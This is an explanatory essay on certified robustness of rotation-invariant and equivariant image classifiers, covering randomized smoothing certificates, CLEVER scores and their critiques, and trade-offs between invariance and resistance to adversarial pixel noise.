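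Building in reflections doesn't shorten the interval, because mirroring a copy of $x$ rotated by $\varphi$ gives the mirror image of $x$ rotated by $-\varphi$, which is generally not a rotation of $x$. But with a p4m network, the certificate for $x$ also covers every rotation of its mirror image.

A full-circle certificate, which guarantees the same prediction at every rotation of an image, suits a tissue patch but not a handwritten 6, which looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The chaining argument doesn't rule out a full-circle certificate, because the certificate covers only the rotations of one image.

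### Adding pixel noise

The derivation above is a special case of a theorem that *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves for any group. If an invariant classifier gives the same answer for every image in some set, it also gives that answer for every image in the orbits of those images. In the derivation, the set contains the rotations from −45 to 45 degrees. The paper uses the theorem mainly for noise, where the set contains every image within a distance $r$ of the input.

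Suppose that smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.25 gives the winning class 90% of the votes. The label is then guaranteed not to change within a distance of $r=0.25\times1.28=0.32$ from the image. If a colour photograph 32 pixels wide typically differs from its quarter turn by 0.2 per colour value, the two are about 11 apart, so the guarantee is far too small to cover the turned image. If the classifier is invariant to quarter turns, the guarantee also covers everything within 0.32 of each of the three turned copies.

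This works only if the vote is invariant, which doesn't follow automatically from an invariant base network. For quarter turns it does follow, if the noise $\eta$ is independent and equally strong at every pixel:

$$\mathbb P\big(f(Qx+\eta)=c\big)=\mathbb P\big(f(x+Q^{-1}\eta)=c\big)=\mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

The first step holds because $f$ is invariant, and the second because rearranging such noise doesn't change its distribution. The equation applies to the true vote shares, so counts from two finite samples may still differ slightly.

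Symmetry can also extend a guarantee that covers both rotation and pixel changes. Suppose TSS certifies a label for every turn from −45 to 45 degrees followed by any pixel change $\delta$ of length up to $\varepsilon$. If the base network is p4-invariant, the label stays the same after a turn by any angle followed by such a change. The earlier proof still applies because $Q$ doesn't change the length of $\delta$.

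Schuchardt and Günnemann tested their certificates on digits and 3D shapes stored as sets of points, for which every rotation is exact. They moved the points by a total distance of 0.1 and then rotated the set by up to 10 degrees. The share of samples both correct and certified fell almost to zero at 2 degrees with the ordinary noise certificate, but hardly changed with the angle when they used the invariance-aware certificates. They list invariances of 2D images among the cases they did not cover, but their proof for rearrangements applies to quarter turns of a pixel grid.

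Knowing the invariance can strengthen this guarantee for rotations of a set of points, but not for shifts. The gain is large when the data are small compared with the noise. In one such case, with noise of 0.5 and 80% of the votes, the guaranteed distance rose from 0.4 to 0.73. In the test with rotated point sets, however, the stronger guarantee didn't certify any additional samples.

### Outputs that should turn with the input

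Schuchardt and colleagues extended the idea to equivariant tasks such as outlining a tumour. They call a prediction robust if

$$d\big(f(x),\,(T'_g)^{-1}f(T_gx')\big)\le\delta$$

for every $g$ in the group and every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The definition turns the second output back before comparing it with the first. With $\varepsilon=0$, it limits the equivariance error alone. If the group contains only the identity, it is the usual definition of robustness to noise.

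For an exactly equivariant network, $(T'_g)^{-1}f(T_gx')=f(x')$, so the left-hand side doesn't depend on $g$ and an ordinary noise certificate proves the combined guarantee. Smoothing preserves equivariance if both the noise and the way of combining the outputs respect the symmetry. For quarter turns, independent pixel noise and a separate vote at each pixel meet these conditions.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) applies smoothing to a steerable network that predicts the angle of a turned digit, a task for which an invariant output would be useless. An earlier smoothing method failed completely at noise levels of 0.5 and above, while the new method could use stronger noise and so obtain larger certificates. The reported averages come from only ten test images.

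### What CLEVER scores can prove

The results so far extend a noise certificate from one image to its rotated copies without enlarging the certificate. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that equivariance tightens "certified robustness bounds" under the CLEVER framework.

CLEVER comes from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Suppose that the winning class leads another class by a margin $m$, and that this lead changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance as the pixels change. The other class then can't catch up within a distance of

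$$\frac{m}{L}.$$

With a margin of 2 and $L=4$, the prediction is safe from that class up to a distance of 0.5. This guarantee is proven, but it requires knowing $L$, the steepest slope anywhere near the image. CLEVER measures the slope at random points and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory. If that estimate is too low, the score is too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example adds a step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounded value is constant except where it jumps from one level to the next, so the measured slopes are almost all zero. CLEVER then rates the network as extremely robust, although rounding has hardly changed what it does. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theorem's conditions but doesn't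 solve the problem. If a ramp takes up a thousandth of a line, 100 random points on the line will all miss it about 90% of the time.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later adapted the score to such input steps by using an approximate slope. This handles known rounding steps, but the result is still an estimate.

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues states that the margin is equally steep at every member of an orbit. This is correct for an invariant classifier and quarter turns, and the margin itself is also equal, but equal margins can all be small. For example, a classifier that labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise is exactly invariant to quarter turns. For an image 28 pixels wide with an average of 0.7, the nearest image with the other label is 5.6 away. For an average of 0.501, it is only 0.028 away in all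 four orientations.

The end of the proof wrongly equates the steepest slope in a whole neighbourhood with the slope at $x$ itself. Invariance only makes the slopes at corresponding points equal. A further theorem compares small changes along the orbit with changes at right angles to it. For the p4 networks in the experiments, an image's orbit under rotation contains at most four separate images, so there are no small changes along it. Even for a continuous group, the theorem does not protect the network against changes that lead off the orbit, as most pixel noise does.

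The reported results are accuracies under attack, with no CLEVER scores or certificates. The ten-layer equivariant network reached its 64.96% accuracy under attack without adversarial training, close to the 67.0% that an ordinary network reached with it. When the attack could change each pixel value five times as much, the figures were 37.80% and 42.1%. This is evidence that the design can help, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. These results and the mixed ones on damaged images don't support a general claim about certified robustness.

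### Invariance and resistance to noise

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that networks with built-in rotation symmetry were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But several studies have found that networks with more invariance are less resistant to pixel noise.

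*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies a task with two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. If grey is 0, white 1 and black −1, a linear classifier can separate the two images with a gap of 2. If it must also give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the average brightness. The gap then shrinks to $2/\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixels, or 0.07 for an image 28 pixels wide. With quarter turns instead of shifts, an off-centre dot has only four possible positions, and the same calculation gives a gap of 1.

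Singla and colleagues proved that some infinitely wide convolutional networks behave like this linear classifier, and real networks came close to doing so. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, fully connected networks also resisted attacks better than shift-invariant ones, and weakening the invariance improved resistance.

But an invariant classifier doesn't have to be this fragile. For example, a classifier could add the largest and smallest pixel values and check whether the sum is positive. Its answer stays the same however the pixels are rearranged, so it is invariant to all whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. To make it misclassify the white dot as black, an attacker has to lower the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, a change of length 0.71 whatever the size of the image. So the weakness in the earlier example comes from what the networks learned as well as from the symmetry.

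Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) note in *Can we have it all?* that an exactly rotation-invariant classifier is as easy to fool on rotated images as on the originals, because an attacker can rotate the harmful noise along with the image. They also prove a trade-off in a simple statistical model where rotation rearranges the features. If the strongest single feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, a classifier with 90% accuracy on rotated inputs can have at most 40% accuracy under attack. For an exactly invariant classifier, accuracy on rotated inputs equals ordinary accuracy, so the theorem reduces to a known trade-off between accuracy and resistance to noise and adds no penalty for the invariance.

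Their experiments do show a trade-off in practice, since training with larger and larger random rotations made both ordinary and p4 networks more stable under rotation but easier to fool with pixel noise. The table shows the effect of adding rotations of up to 180 degrees to the adversarial training of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on randomly turned images | Accuracy under attack |
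|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Rotated images first, then both in increasing strength | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Part of the decline may come from the data, since CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly upright, and part comes from the training procedure. Kamath and colleagues first trained a network on rotated images and then increased the rotations and the noise step by step. This network did better on all three measures than one trained with both at full strength from the start, but it still resisted noise less well than the network trained without rotated images.
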